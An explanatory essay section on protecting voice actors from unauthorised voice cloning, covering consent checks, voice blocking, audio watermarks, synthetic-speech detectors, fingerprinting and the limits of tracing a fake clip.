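Speechify's new check seems to be weak. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students prepared for US regulators, alleges that the service accepts a recording no matter what the speaker says. Users can also upload a 5- to 60-second file. The students copied Joe Biden's voice from a speech. They also found no working filter on the text the voices read, even for Speechify's licensed celebrity voices, which include Gwyneth Paltrow's. The complaint comes from an advocacy group, but anyone with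 a Speechify account could repeat its tests.

A service can also refuse to copy certain voices. ElevenLabs told Consumer Reports in 2025 that it blocked the voices of hundreds of public figures, according to Biometric Update, and ElevenLabs' *Safety* still lists blocked celebrity voices among its safeguards. Such blocking could protect a star like James Earl Jones, but the actor behind Fishstick is unlikely to be on the list. A register that any working actor could join would help her more. She might have to submit her character voices too, if they differ enough from her own.

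All these checks belong to a service, so someone who runs a downloaded model at home never meets them.

### Watermarks and signed records

If a copy does get made, the service can mark the audio it produces. A watermark is a faint pattern in the sound that matching software can find later. A signed record of origin is attached to the file and identifies its source, with a cryptographic signature that exposes tampering. ElevenLabs uses C2PA, a common standard for such records. If someone plays the clip aloud and records it on a phone, the new file won't have the record.

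A watermark is part of the sound itself, but it often doesn't survive ordinary processing. Developers have often tested their watermarks against only a few kinds of interference, so *SoK* (2025) set up a test with 22 kinds in 109 configurations. *CRAW* (Chernin and Fetaya, 2026) reports that earlier watermarks fail when speech passes through noise-reduction software or a neural codec, an AI system that compresses sound and then rebuilds it. Both are routine in storing and sending audio, so a clip can lose its watermark without anyone trying to remove it. The design in *CRAW* resisted these changes better than earlier ones did. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (Juvela, 2026) found that training a watermark on two well-chosen codecs helped it survive others that were not used in training.

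People who download a voice model can skip a watermarking step that runs after the speech is generated. *P2Mark* (2025) instead builds the watermark into the model, so the speech is marked as it is generated. This watermark held up about as well overall as two established ones, although all three did poorly against some common kinds of noise and filtering. Developers still have to choose to include it, and people can keep using older models that don't have it.

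Finding a watermark is therefore good evidence of where a clip came from, while failing to find one proves very little.

### Detecting synthetic speech

Other software looks for traces that speech generators leave by accident. Developers train it on real and synthetic recordings until it can tell them apart. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper that promotes the winner, reports that 13 systems scored above 95% on an outside leaderboard in October 2026.

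How well detectors work depends heavily on which model made the speech. Jin and colleagues ran nine detectors on real recordings and on copies from each of 18 models. They reported the equal error rate, the error rate when a detector is set to miss fakes as often as it wrongly flags real speech. Random guessing would give 50%. The median rate was 0.67% for copies from one model, OZSpeech, but 41% for Qwen3-TTS, which needs only three seconds of audio to copy a voice. These were research detectors, and the leaderboard suggests that the best systems now do considerably better.

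Detectors also do worse outside the laboratory. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) cites a test on real-world deepfakes from 2024, many from social media, in which a standard performance measure fell by about half compared with earlier tests. *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kim, 2026) describes a competition that kept the generators secret from entrants, because a detector fitted too closely to familiar generators fails on others.

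Even a detector that is right 95% of the time could give a performer searching for copies mostly false warnings if few of the clips are fake. Suppose the barista's agent checks 10,000 clips that players have posted, of which 100 are fake. If the detector is equally accurate on fake and genuine clips, it would find 95 of the fakes and wrongly flag 495 genuine clips, so about five in six of its warnings would be false.

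A synthetic-speech detector can't determine whether the actor gave permission. If the actor has licensed a replica, the AI character's ordinary replies are synthetic too, and a detector should flag them just as it flags an unlicensed copy.

### Finding and removing clips

Once someone identifies an unlicensed clip, a platform can compute a fingerprint, a compact code derived from its sound, and look for uploads that match. This can catch reposts of the same clip but not new sentences in the same voice. The NO FAKES Act would require many sites to block such reposts.

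Finding new sentences in a copied voice requires software that recognises the performer. YouTube has such a system for faces. A person submits a reference image, YouTube searches uploaded videos for likely matches, and the person reviews them and can ask for removal. A match doesn't trigger removal automatically, partly because YouTube protects parody and satire, according to eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities*.

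YouTube's detection system is less useful to voice actors because it does not yet search for voices. YouTube was working to add voice search in 2026, according to PPC Land, and tells people who enrol that it may ask for a voice reference later. Until then, an actor can use the site's ordinary privacy complaint, but only after she or someone she knows has found the copy of her voice. Even with voice search, the system would not cover private messages or small forums.

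### What a trace can do for the performer

Suppose a stranger posts a clip in which the barista's voice endorses a candidate for mayor. A detector may give the actor evidence that the speech is synthetic. If the clip carries a watermark or signed record, or if a company's own classifier identifies it, she may also learn which service made it. ElevenLabs offers a public tool that checks for audio made with its own service. If the game's operator kept its logs, it could search them and confirm that the licensed character never produced the line. This evidence would support a takedown request and help her answer journalists.

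A performer may not be able to identify the person who made an unlicensed copy of their voice. A voice-cloning service can perhaps trace the clip to an account, but the Consumer Federation of America alleges that Speechify asks new users only for an email address and doesn't verify their names. If the person used a downloaded model without a watermark, there may be no service that can trace the clip.

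Each of these steps also begins after somebody has heard the clip and told her about it. Xu notes that detection works only after the attack. If the stranger posts the endorsement the night before the election, she might prove by the end of the week that she never said it, but people will already have voted.
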